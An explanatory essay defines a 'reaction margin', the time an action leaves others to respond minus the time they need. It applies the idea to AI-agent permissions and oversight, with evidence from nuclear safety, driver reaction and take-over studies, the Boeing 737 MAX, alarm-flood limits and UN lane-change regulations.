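# Leaving others time to react as a design goal for AI systems

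## What a reaction margin is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with limited human direction. Suppose a company lets an agent delete old data, and the agent schedules a folder for deletion in ten minutes. The agent has permission to delete the folder, but an engineer knows that a colleague still needs it. She gets an automatic alert four minutes after the agent schedules the deletion. She takes five minutes to read the alert and work out which data it concerns, and another three to stop the job. She finishes at minute twelve, two minutes after the folder is deleted.

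The reaction margin of an action is the time it leaves another party to respond, minus the time that party needs to respond effectively:

reaction margin = time available − time needed

The time available runs from the first moment the other party could notice the action to the last moment at which a response still helps. The time needed is how long that party takes to notice, decide and act, plus how long the response takes to have effect. The engineer had six minutes available, from minute four to minute ten, and needed eight, so the margin was minus two minutes. When the margin is negative, the response comes too late even if the person responding makes no mistakes.

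"Reaction margin" is not an established term, and no single literature covers the subject. The idea draws on road-traffic research, the rules of electronic markets, the operation of computing and power systems, reactor and fire safety, and recent work on AI agents whose output people must review.

The closest precedent for the formula comes from nuclear power. During a fire in a plant, operators may have to open valves or reset equipment by hand, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants evidence beforehand that they can do it in time. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) defines available time as the period from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences of not taking it. Operators examine the data and decide what to do during the diagnosis time. The implementation time includes fetching tools, walking to the spot,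 doing the work and checking that it had the desired effect. The two, plus an allowance for uncertainty, must fit within the available time. The NRC uses "time margin" for that allowance, which planners add as a buffer. The reaction margin is the available time minus the diagnosis and implementation times, and it can be negative.

Fire engineers make a similar calculation for buildings. As Kuligowski, Gwynne and colleagues explain, they compare the available safe egress time with the required safe egress time. The required time is the less reliable estimate, because engineers often calculate it with simple equations and have no comprehensive model of how people decide to leave.

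### Where the clock starts and stops

The time available starts at the first sign that a response may be needed, not when the action starts. In the NRC's timeline, a fire may grow unseen for a while, and the operators' time runs only from the first indication. *FLUID* (2026), which concerns AI systems that guide people through practical tasks, puts the start at the earliest video frame with a specific sign that the person may need help. Beginning a certain step is not enough. By the same standard, the engineer's time would not start at a log entry that looks like a thousand others.

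When the time to react runs out depends on which responses are still possible. The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can stop or undo an action or its harm. For a deletion without a backup, it is minute ten. If the company keeps a backup for a week, stopping the job is still useless after minute ten, but the folder can be restored for days. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for automated cars, formalises the same idea as the "last safe intervention time". This is how long a car can stay on its planned path before it must begin an emergency manoeuvre to avoid unreasonable risk, and it is zero once no manoeuvre would suffice. It can differ between a car that can only brake and one that can also steer.

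That definition ends the period at the last moment a response can begin, which is earlier than the last moment it can take effect. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a paper on AI agents that play video games, defines its "response window" the same way. On this definition, the engineer's window closes at minute seven because stopping the job takes three minutes. The window is then three minutes long, but she needs five minutes for reading, so the margin is again minus two minutes. Either convention works if the three minutes needed to stop the job are subtracted only once.

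*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) lists 19 documented windows in everyday systems, ranging from double-click timeouts of under a second to login approvals that stay open for ten seconds or more.

The time needed to react also has parts. *Timing the Message* (2025), which models how people respond to spoken notifications, separates the time to comprehend a message, the delay before the person starts to act, and the time to follow the instruction through. Waiting can add to this total. The game agents in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* handle one request at a time, so an event that appears just after a request is not handled until the next one. If each request takes a time L, the first response comes between L and 2L after the event, and only a window of at least 2L is always long enough. A person who checks a dashboard once an hour has the same problem, with longer delays. The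 party short of time may also be a machine, as in the game example. In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026), human operators completed most of a set of timed manipulation tasks that AI-driven robots struggled to finish.

Both quantities vary from case to case, and an average margin can mislead. Suppose the alert goes out at once, giving the engineer the full ten minutes, and she is equally likely to need any amount of time from four to twelve minutes. The average margin is plus two minutes, but she is late one time in four. The NRC's fire guidance similarly distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown only that the action is feasible.

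In its later *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022), the NRC turns this into a calculation. Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Pc is the probability that people make a mistake although they have enough time, including mistakes caused by a sense of time pressure. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). If the engineer is late in 25 per cent of cases and would err in 10 per cent of the rest, she fails about a third of the time. A positive margin therefore makes a good response possible but does not guarantee one. Estimating the two times is hard even in this well-studied setting. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop that gathered specialists' advice on how to estimate them.

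### Time to collision

A well-known measure of this kind in road-traffic research is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. *PRISMA* (2023), a paper on estimating crash risk, credits the definition to Hayward (1972). For a car catching up with the one ahead, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 25 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives 2.5 seconds.

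The driver cannot spend all 2.5 seconds on noticing and deciding, because braking uses up part of them. Suppose the car ahead holds its speed and her brakes take off 5 m/s every second. Losing the 10 m/s difference takes two seconds, and in that time the gap shrinks by a further 10 m. She must start braking while at least 10 m remain, which is 1.5 seconds from now. The braking lasts two seconds but costs only one of the original 2.5, because slowing down also postpones the collision. In general:

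time left to start braking = time to collision − closing speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

On a wet road that halves her braking power, the time subtracted for braking grows from one second to two. She then has half a second to see the danger and move her foot, although the time to collision is the same as on the dry road. *PRISMA* makes a similar point about another common indicator, the deceleration a driver would need to avoid a crash. It indicates risk only when compared with the deceleration the brakes can deliver.

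Researchers account for all this roughly by setting a threshold. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) reports that earlier studies set the minimum time to collision for drivers to react safely at between 1.5 and 4 seconds, and it adopts 1.5. By that threshold, the car in the example is not in conflict with the car ahead on either road, but 1.5 seconds seems too short for the wet one.

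Time to collision also misses the danger of following too closely. It assumes that both cars hold their current speed, so two cars at the same speed never collide, however small the gap. At 30 m/s with 15 m between them, the follower is half a second behind. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) notes that a driver so close may fail to react if the leader brakes suddenly, so the margin is too small even before the leader brakes.

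### Three things an action can use up

The deletion and the closing gap both concern the time for one response. Even when each action leaves enough time for a response, many actions at once can exceed the other party's capacity to respond. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to check an item, and every item waits an hour before it takes effect. A single item has a margin of fifty minutes. If an agent submits twenty together, she can check six within the hour, and the other fourteen take effect unread. Her review capacity, the number of items she can examine properly in a given time, is six an hour. A longer wait would help with a single burst of twenty, but not if twenty arrived every hour, because the backlog would grow by fourteen an hour.

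The NRC's fire guidance covers this under staffing, separately from the timeline for each task. An operator assigned manual actions in the plan should not also serve on the fire brigade for the same fire, and nobody should have simultaneous tasks that keep them from meeting the analysed times.

An action can also shorten the time people have to undo it. If an agent deletes a folder but leaves the backups alone, the owner has a week to recover the contents. If the agent clears the backups an hour later, the owner has only that hour, even though the first deletion was no faster and created no more work for anyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write, defend and test software, proposes making the time needed to reverse an action the main condition for letting machines act quickly. An accountable person would define in advance which actions a machine may take without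 asking, and each would have to be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. However, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions.

### Why permissions miss the problem

Permissions usually specify which actions a user or program may take, but rarely how fast, how often or with how much notice. NIST, the US standards institute, describes role-based access control as a system in which administrators give each user one or more roles, each with certain privileges. A privilege to delete files allows its holder to delete one a day or a thousand a second, which mattered less when the holder was a person at a keyboard.

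Permission systems for AI agents have mostly kept to this pattern. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems and tried out five commercial agents. Some systems have users choose from fixed options such as always, once or never, and others let them write rules in ordinary language or a structured form. Michael and Roesner sort the systems by how users specify a policy and how the software translates and enforces it. Their categories don't include pace or notice. This gap reflects what designers have attended to more than what software can express, since one of the 21 systems accepts arbitrary code as a policy, and a user could presumably write a speed limit in it.

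*RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, is a partial exception. It can cap the size of a single action and the total number of calls to a tool. But a cap of one hundred deletions still allows an agent to make all one hundred in the first second. The step that extracts these caps also finds only limits stated in the user's request, so it adds none if the user never thought about quantity.

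Requesting approval more often is an obvious remedy, but it draws on the same limited attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It recommends that tools show more clearly whether an action is reversible and distinguish what an agent may technically do from what the user meant it to do.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, treat authorisation and oversight separately. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts within its permissions, while oversight depends on whether a reviewer can keep up with the pace and volume of the agent's decisions. Agents can stay entirely within their permissions and still act too quickly for a reviewer to keep up. A similar gap appears in the EU's AI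 Act, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this provision assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time. The reaction margin determines whether an overseer can use the stop button before the harm is done.

### Safety and speed

An actor can keep itself safe while leaving others no time to react. A car with excellent brakes may stop hard and miss an object in the road, while the driver behind, who sees the hazard later and has weaker brakes, runs into the car. The last safe intervention time in *The Safety Shell* describes how long the automated car itself can wait before intervening. The reaction margin applies the same reasoning to the driver behind.

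A large margin is also different from slowness. A deletion that runs for a month leaves its owner almost no time to react if they hear of it in the last minute. An instant deletion leaves a week if the owner learns of it at once and a backup is kept that long. In the opening example, postponing the deletion by two minutes would only bring the margin to zero. With the deletion still at minute ten, the margin would be plus two minutes if the alert were sent immediately, or plus one if the alert were clear enough to read in two minutes instead of five.

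Delay can also do harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the example of a computer that is leaking data, which a security system should disconnect immediately, without waiting to consult a person. Waiting would give time to the attacker, who has no claim to it. The computer's legitimate users do have a claim, and they need a quick way to restore the connection if the system was wrong.

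## How long people and machines take to respond

Drivers react much faster when they expect to brake. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) summarises a much-cited review in which Green (2000) estimated that a driver who fully expects to brake takes 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to react. His estimate was 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common event, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object moving suddenly into the car's path. The car then needs more time to slow down.

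Surprise is hard to study because people who know they are in a braking experiment expect to brake. For *Driver's brake-reaction times*, Johansson and Rumar stopped 321 drivers on an open highway and told them they would hear a signal to brake within the next ten kilometres. The resulting distribution therefore describes drivers who expected the signal. The researchers also tested five drivers repeatedly, with and without a warning, so their evidence on real surprise came from five people. Road designers later needed similar figures to work out how far ahead a driver must be able to see to stop in time. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which covers four coordinated studies, gives a mean response time of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object.

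The result also depends on when the researcher starts timing. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, distinguishes between starting when the driver first has a clear view of an obstacle and starting when the driver first perceives it. The earlier start is the right one for the reaction margin, because timing from perception leaves out the time the driver takes to notice the obstacle and makes the margin look larger than it is.

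### Surprise and urgency

Summala (2000) objected that Green's figures neglect urgency, and later evidence supports him. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of experiments in which the car ahead brakes. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Drivers responded sooner if they were following more closely when the braking began, and how closely they were following accounted for 88 per cent of the variation between experiments.

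Engström and colleagues at Waymo, an automated-driving company, explain this in terms of surprise. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake, so its brake lights are no reason for an emergency stop. On their account, response time starts at the first observation that contradicts what the driver expected. Evidence then builds up until the driver acts, and builds up faster when the car ahead brakes hard.

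They tested the idea on recordings from a study that followed more than 3,000 US drivers in their daily lives. For each incident, annotators marked the first surprising sign on the video. They also marked the moment when the image of the car ahead was growing fast enough to make it plain that the gap was closing. The interval between the two is the ramp-up time. In 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, the best-fitting line was:

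response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A linear formula predicts that a driver who sees the danger all at once responds in about 0.6 seconds, while one who sees it emerge over two seconds takes about 1.6. Individual drivers varied widely, and the time the danger took to emerge accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation. In four simulator studies used to check the formula, mean response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. The formula predicted 0.94 and 2.36 seconds for those two extremes, so it ranked them correctly but underestimated the slower one by 0.8 seconds.

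Computer models can replace the annotators. Engström and colleagues demonstrate one that forecasts where another car will be a second later. The surprise at each moment is the negative logarithm of the forecast probability of what actually happened. An outcome with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. The model adds up the surprise over time, with earlier surprise gradually fading, and the simulated driver brakes or swerves when the total reaches a threshold. A low threshold causes needless emergency stops, and a high one causes late responses. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) builds a similar mechanism into a fuller model of how drivers avoid collisions.

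*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes using such measures while developers test an automated car and while it is driving. In principle, the car could then estimate how long others would need to understand a planned manoeuvre, and signal earlier if they would need more time.

These findings complicate the formula for the reaction margin, because the time needed to respond depends partly on the time available. When a conflict develops slowly, people have longer to respond, and they use some of the extra time. Someone estimating a margin therefore has to take both times from the same kind of situation.

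### Taking over from automation

In partly automated cars, drivers must watch the road throughout. At higher levels of automation, they may do something else until the car issues a take-over request. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car, and almost all the others used simulators.

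Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average to drivers' takeover time, whereas a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over than the first. Experiments that average over repeated trials may therefore underestimate how long drivers would take in a rare real emergency. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones.

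Drivers also took longer when they had longer. Zhang and colleagues report these figures from an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), and the last column subtracts the second from the first:

| Time the driver had | Mean take-over time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers given seven seconds instead of three used about two of the four extra seconds and left the rest as margin. This comparison is rough because the rows come from different experiments.

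Measured times can overstate how long people need. The 19.79-second mean comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. Measured times can also understate how long people need, because the clock stops when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, whether or not the driver does it well. Martens and Zhang (2020) make this point about their own data in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Reviewers who also considered the quality of the take-over have suggested longer allowances. Less than seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver according to one review, and ten seconds is adequate according to another.

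### The Boeing 737 MAX

A mistaken assumption about reaction time contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had a software function, MCAS, that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a mistaken MCAS activation as a "runaway stabiliser", a familiar fault in which a motor keeps moving the adjustable part of the tail. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise and deal with this fault within four seconds.

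Boeing had early evidence against its four-second assumption. In 2012 simulator sessions, one of its test pilots reacted in about four seconds, helped by teamwork in the cockpit, but another took more than ten seconds and found the situation "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough, which would have put the problem in the most severe hazard category, but Boeing kept its original assumption.

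Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the same reading also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but none of these warnings.

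MCAS also differed from a typical runaway stabiliser, which moves continuously. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds, stopped, and started again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. The Lion Air crew countered more than twenty of these inputs in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They pulled back on the control column within about three seconds, much as Boeing had assumed, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem. They then switched off the electric motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. The time to their first movement would have been a very poor estimate of the time they needed to respond effectively.

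An international panel of aviation authorities, which the House Committee quotes, found no studies to support the FAA's figures for pilot reaction time. After the first crash, the FAA also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its new instructions and react within ten seconds. The committee's chair called this assumption "tragically wrong", AINonline reported in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to react in 2012.

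The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing, and the makers of other large passenger aircraft, to consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond promptly. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. Clearer displays would reduce the time pilots need to respond, whereas Boeing's revision of MCAS mainly gave them more time. The new design compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It makes only one input per event, which pilots can always overcome by pulling on the column.

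### Thirty minutes without the operator

Nuclear designers avoid depending on a quick human response. In *Early initiation of safety systems*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors that safety systems should keep a facility within safe limits for about 30 minutes without needing operators to act. The period starts when instruments first indicate that the plant needs protection, and operators may still act during it.

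The 30 minutes is a design minimum, not an estimate of how long operators will take. For manual actions with a time limit, the American Nuclear Society publishes *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a standard for calculating, validating and tracking the times. The FAA's four-second figure had no comparable support.

Automatic systems require money for equipment and a response that a machine can safely carry out alone. They are usually fast enough, and some trading systems respond within microseconds. But MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, also responded promptly to a sensor reading that was wrong. A fast automatic response is useful only if the machine has detected the right problem, and people may need time to correct the response if it has not.

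### Limits on alarms

Process industries such as oil refining limit the number of alarms that reach each control-room operator. An alarm here means a signal that calls for the operator to do something. The best-known limits come from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), whose guide *Alarm Systems* (2024) is now in its fourth edition. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) sets EEMUA's recommendations beside figures from industry:

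| | EEMUA recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms per 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The recommended average leaves an operator ten minutes for each alarm. At the peak rate in the power industry, a new alarm arrives every 1.7 seconds, slightly longer than Green's estimate of how long a surprised driver takes to brake. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", a rate that an operator cannot manage effectively. The flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, which gives the operator a chance to catch up.

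These limits amount to estimates of review capacity, but the evidence behind them is fairly weak. Emerson, a supplier of control systems, says in *Alarm management by numbers* that an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, citing three industry publications. It adds that such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write them. Exceeding the limit creates a backlog, and ABB, another supplier, warns that in extreme cases operators may more or less ignore the whole alarm system, including the alarms they would have had time for.

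### Why an average is a poor design value

Most of the driving figures above are averages, and a designer who allows only the average time will leave many people too little. Response times are skewed, with many values close together and a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution, has this shape. Suppose that drivers' response times have a median of 1.2 seconds and that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.4. The time within which a given share of drivers respond is then:

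time = 1.2 s × e^(0.4z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the chosen share in a normal distribution. For 95 per cent of drivers, z is 1.645, which gives 2.3 seconds. The last column below shows how far a car moving at 30 m/s travels in each time.

| Time allowed | Drivers who respond too late | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s (median) | 50% | 36 m |
| 1.3 s (mean) | 42% | 39 m |
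| 2.3 s (95th percentile) | 5% | 70 m |
| 3.0 s (99th percentile) | 1% | 91 m |
| 4.1 s (99.9th percentile) | 0.1% | 124 m |

Each additional second helps fewer drivers than the last. Moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile takes another 0.7 seconds and helps four more drivers in a hundred, while the next 1.1 seconds help fewer than one in a hundred.

Whether to allow for the slowest responders depends on how serious the harm would be and how often the situation arises. If a fleet of automated cars pulls in front of other drivers 10,000 times a day and leaves enough time for 99% of them to respond, about a hundred drivers a day will respond too late, even though the failure rate is only 1%. Many of them will still avoid a crash because they swerve or the automated car speeds up.

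The same fixed buffer does not work everywhere, because take-over times vary more when their mean is higher. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. In the lognormal example, doubling the median to 2.4 seconds also doubles the gap between the median and the 95th percentile, from 1.1 to 2.2 seconds.

High percentiles are also hard to measure. Engström and colleagues fitted their line to 36 incidents. In a random sample of 36 drivers, there is about a 70 per cent chance that none is among the slowest 1 per cent of all drivers. An estimate of the 99th percentile from so few cases therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Vehicle rules nevertheless need definite figures, such as 0.4 or 1.5 seconds.

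### Whose response time to use

A percentile of response times is useful only once the designer has decided which people to count. Engström and colleagues chose unimpaired drivers with "eyes on the conflict". They began with 60 incidents and removed 14 in which the driver had looked away, one with a drowsy driver, five in which the driver did not respond, and a few for technical reasons. Their formula therefore describes attentive drivers and leaves out many of the people most likely to respond late.

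Using an attentive reference driver makes sense for the main purpose of Engström and colleagues, which was to set a standard for an automated car's own responses. Matching an attentive human is a stricter test than matching a distracted one. But when the same reference driver stands in for the people around the car, the test becomes less strict, because assuming that they are all attentive permits the car to leave them less time. Engström and colleagues mention both uses, and a developer who applies a model built for the first to the second will overestimate other people's margins.

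Test pilots usually have more skill than airline crews and know more about the aircraft. If a test pilot needs more than ten seconds to respond, a designer has good reason to expect that some ordinary crews will need longer.

Including distracted people can change the result considerably. Suppose one driver in ten is distracted, with a median response time of 2.4 seconds, and the other nine follow the distribution in the table. An allowance of 2.3 seconds, which is too short for 5 per cent of attentive drivers, would then be too short for about 10 per cent of all drivers, and more than half of those would be distracted. Allowing enough time for distracted drivers as well would mean longer gaps and slower traffic for everyone, and some would object that drivers who look at their phones should bear the consequences themselves.

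That objection is weak when the system's designers have told people they may look away. A driver whose car permits reading until it issues a take-over request is using it as intended, so the relevant response time is that of someone who is reading, perhaps with a device in hand. The same applies to a reviewer of AI work whose employer also gives them other duties. The objection is stronger for a partly automated car, whose driver has agreed to watch the road. Even then, a late response can injure passengers and other road users, who could not have watched the road for the driver.

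## Road rules that reserve time for other drivers

Traffic law already limits how suddenly one driver may make another react. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty behind many national traffic codes, defines giving way as not continuing or resuming a manoeuvre that might compel other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly.

An induced response is braking, swerving or other corrective action that one party's behaviour forces on another. The Convention tolerates induced responses that are not abrupt, and how abrupt they are depends largely on how much time the other party has to respond. A driver who must slow from 130 to 100 km/h can brake gently, at 0.8 m/s², if she has ten seconds. If she has only 1.5 seconds, she must brake at 5.6 m/s².

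A court can decide after a lane change whether another driver had to brake abruptly, but software that changes lanes must determine this before the car moves over. Its designers therefore need figures for how hard the other driver may have to brake and how soon she can start braking.

### The lane-change test in Regulation 79

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) provides such figures. It covers steering equipment, including systems that change lanes on a motorway after the driver switches on the indicator. Manufacturers must meet UN vehicle regulations to get a model approved in the countries that apply them.

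The manoeuvre officially starts when a front tyre touches the lane marking. The system must call it off beforehand if a vehicle approaching in the target lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after that moment, to stay far enough behind. "Far enough" is the distance the car changing lanes travels in one second. The gap at the start must therefore be at least:

gap = (closing speed × 0.4 s) + closing speed² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) + own speed × 1 s

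The first term is the distance the approaching car gains before its driver brakes. The second is the distance it gains while braking to the other car's speed, and the third is the gap that must remain. For a car changing lanes at 100 km/h in front of one doing 130, the closing speed is 8.3 m/s, and the terms come to 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 m, or about 43 m in total. Replacing the 0.4 seconds in the first term with Green's estimate of 1.5 seconds for a surprised driver raises the total to about 52 m.

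A driver who needs longer than 0.4 seconds may still avoid a crash by using up some of the gap that was supposed to remain. The last column below shows how long she can wait before braking at 3 m/s² and still avoid a collision, if the other car left exactly the required gap and holds its speed. She is driving at 130 km/h in every row.

| Speed of the car changing lanes | Required gap | Gap if 1.5 s replaced 0.4 s | Latest start of braking |
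|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 36 m | 39 m | 12.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 52 m | 3.7 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 75 m | 2.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 87 m | 109 m | 1.3 s |

The rule leaves the other driver plenty of margin when the two speeds are similar, but most of it disappears when the speed difference is large. In the last row, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has to brake slightly harder than 3 m/s².

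A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes that approaching vehicles travel no faster than 130 km/h. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a car may approach at 180 km/h, but the system would still accept a 43 m gap when changing lanes at 100 km/h. If the approaching driver started braking after 0.4 seconds, she would need to brake at 7.3 m/s², close to full braking, to avoid a crash. If she took 1.5 seconds to start braking, she would be 9 m away and closing at 22 m/s, and no brakes could prevent a crash.

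Regulation 79 also requires the system to have a rear detection range of at least 55 m, which manufacturers must demonstrate with an approaching motorcycle. With that minimum range, the regulation's formula rules out most lane changes below about 85 km/h, because a car approaching at 130 km/h could be too close before the sensors detected it.

### Does the indicator justify 0.4 seconds?

By Green's estimates, 0.4 seconds is too short a reaction time even for a driver who fully expects to brake. But the formula counts those 0.4 seconds from when the other car's tyre reaches the lane marking, and the approaching driver may have noticed earlier that the car was about to change lanes. Regulation 79 requires the tyre to reach the marking three to five seconds after the driver switches on the indicator. If the indicator is the first sign that the approaching driver may need to respond, she has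 at least 3.4 seconds before she must brake.

However, drivers often indicate while they wait for a gap, so someone approaching at speed may reasonably expect an indicating car to stay in its lane. On the account of Engström and colleagues, her response time then starts when the car contradicts that expectation by moving sideways. Regulation 79 bars this movement during the first second of indicating but sets no minimum time between the start of the movement and the tyre reaching the lane marking. A system could indicate for three seconds in the middle of its lane and then move across quickly, leaving the approaching driver little more than 0.4 seconds to react from the start of the movement.

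Other drivers may also not see the signal in time. A lorry may hide it, or the approaching car may come round a bend when the indicator has already been on for two seconds. The indicator therefore justifies the short figure only for drivers who see it and prepare to brake, and the test does not check whether they could do so.

### Objections to the required gap

Germany argued in February 2020 that the test was too strict. *UN R79* (2020), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises its proposal. Lane-change systems were already on the road under EU exemptions, and Germany considered them safe and saw no benefit in forcing manufacturers to modify them. It objected that the formula ignores how the two vehicles' speeds change during the manoeuvre, and so requires gaps that seldom occur in some traffic. Germany wanted to let each manufacturer specify its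 own formula, as long as it kept to the same safety principle.

Such a formula might include acceleration by the car changing lanes or deceleration by the one approaching, according to the agenda for a meeting that September, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2020). Counting the acceleration seems fair because the system controls it, but it would not change the result much. If the car in the 100 km/h example accelerates at 1 m/s², the approaching car gains about 11 m on it instead of 15 m.

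Counting on the approaching driver to slow down is harder to defend. The existing formula uses her actual speed, so it already accounts for any slowing she has done. A formula that also predicts further slowing relies on a courtesy, and if she doesn't slow as predicted, she has less time than the rule was meant to reserve. Separate formulas for each manufacturer would also make it harder for other drivers to learn what to expect.

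The working party asked the German and Dutch experts to prepare a revised proposal. In a more modest request, recorded in another *UN R79* (2020) entry on GlobalAutoRegs, the associations of car makers and parts suppliers asked for tolerances on the critical distance. The car makers' association later withdrew that request, and the working party adopted the rest of the package.

### Lane changes without a driver

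The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car along a motorway at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. Since January 2023 it has also allowed these systems to change lanes. When changing lanes, the systems must aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down at all, particularly when the change is not urgent, as in overtaking. If traffic makes some braking necessary and no more specific traffic rule covers the situation, the test from Regulation 79 applies, but with a change to the 0.4 seconds.

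The system may allow the other driver 0.4 seconds only if its sensors have detected the approaching vehicle's full width for at least one second while the automated car was already moving sideways and before its tyre crossed the marking. Otherwise it must allow 1.4 seconds from the crossing. If the automated car can detect the other vehicle's full width, the other driver can probably see the automated car, so in either case she gets about 1.4 seconds of visible movement before she must brake. This largely answers the objection to Regulation 79, because the time allowed no longer depends on how she interprets an indicator. However, 1.4 seconds is still slightly less than Green's 1.5 seconds for a surprise, and much less than many distracted drivers need.

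The test also applies when a lane appears empty. The system must assume that a vehicle is just beyond its detection range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. To change lanes at 100 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit, it must be able to detect vehicles about 81 m behind it.

The regulation protects other drivers less when the automated car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which it does if its own driver ignores a request to take over or something important fails. The manoeuvre may include moving to the hard shoulder. The car must then aim to keep the other driver's braking below 3.7 m/s². It may assume that the other driver brakes at once if it has indicated for three seconds and moved sideways in full view for one second. The remaining gap can be as short as the distance travelled in half a second if the car is moving towards slower traffic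 or the hard shoulder. The table applies the different tests to the same pair of speeds, 100 and 130 km/h.

| Test | Braking starts after | Hardest braking | Gap that must remain | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79 | 0.4 s | 3 m/s² | 1 s | 43 m |
| Regulation 157, other vehicle seen for 1 s | 0.4 s | 3 m/s² | 1 s | 43 m |
| Regulation 157, otherwise | 1.4 s | 3 m/s² | 1 s | 51 m |
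| Regulation 157, minimum risk manoeuvre, least strict case | 0 s | 3.7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 23 m |

Under the rule in the last row, other drivers get a smaller margin because a failing car in a fast lane also endangers them. This is reasonable only if such manoeuvres are rare, since an automated car that often had to make them would routinely leave people the smaller gap.

Regulation 157 expects much more of the automated car when someone else cuts in. It must avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is longer than:

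closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

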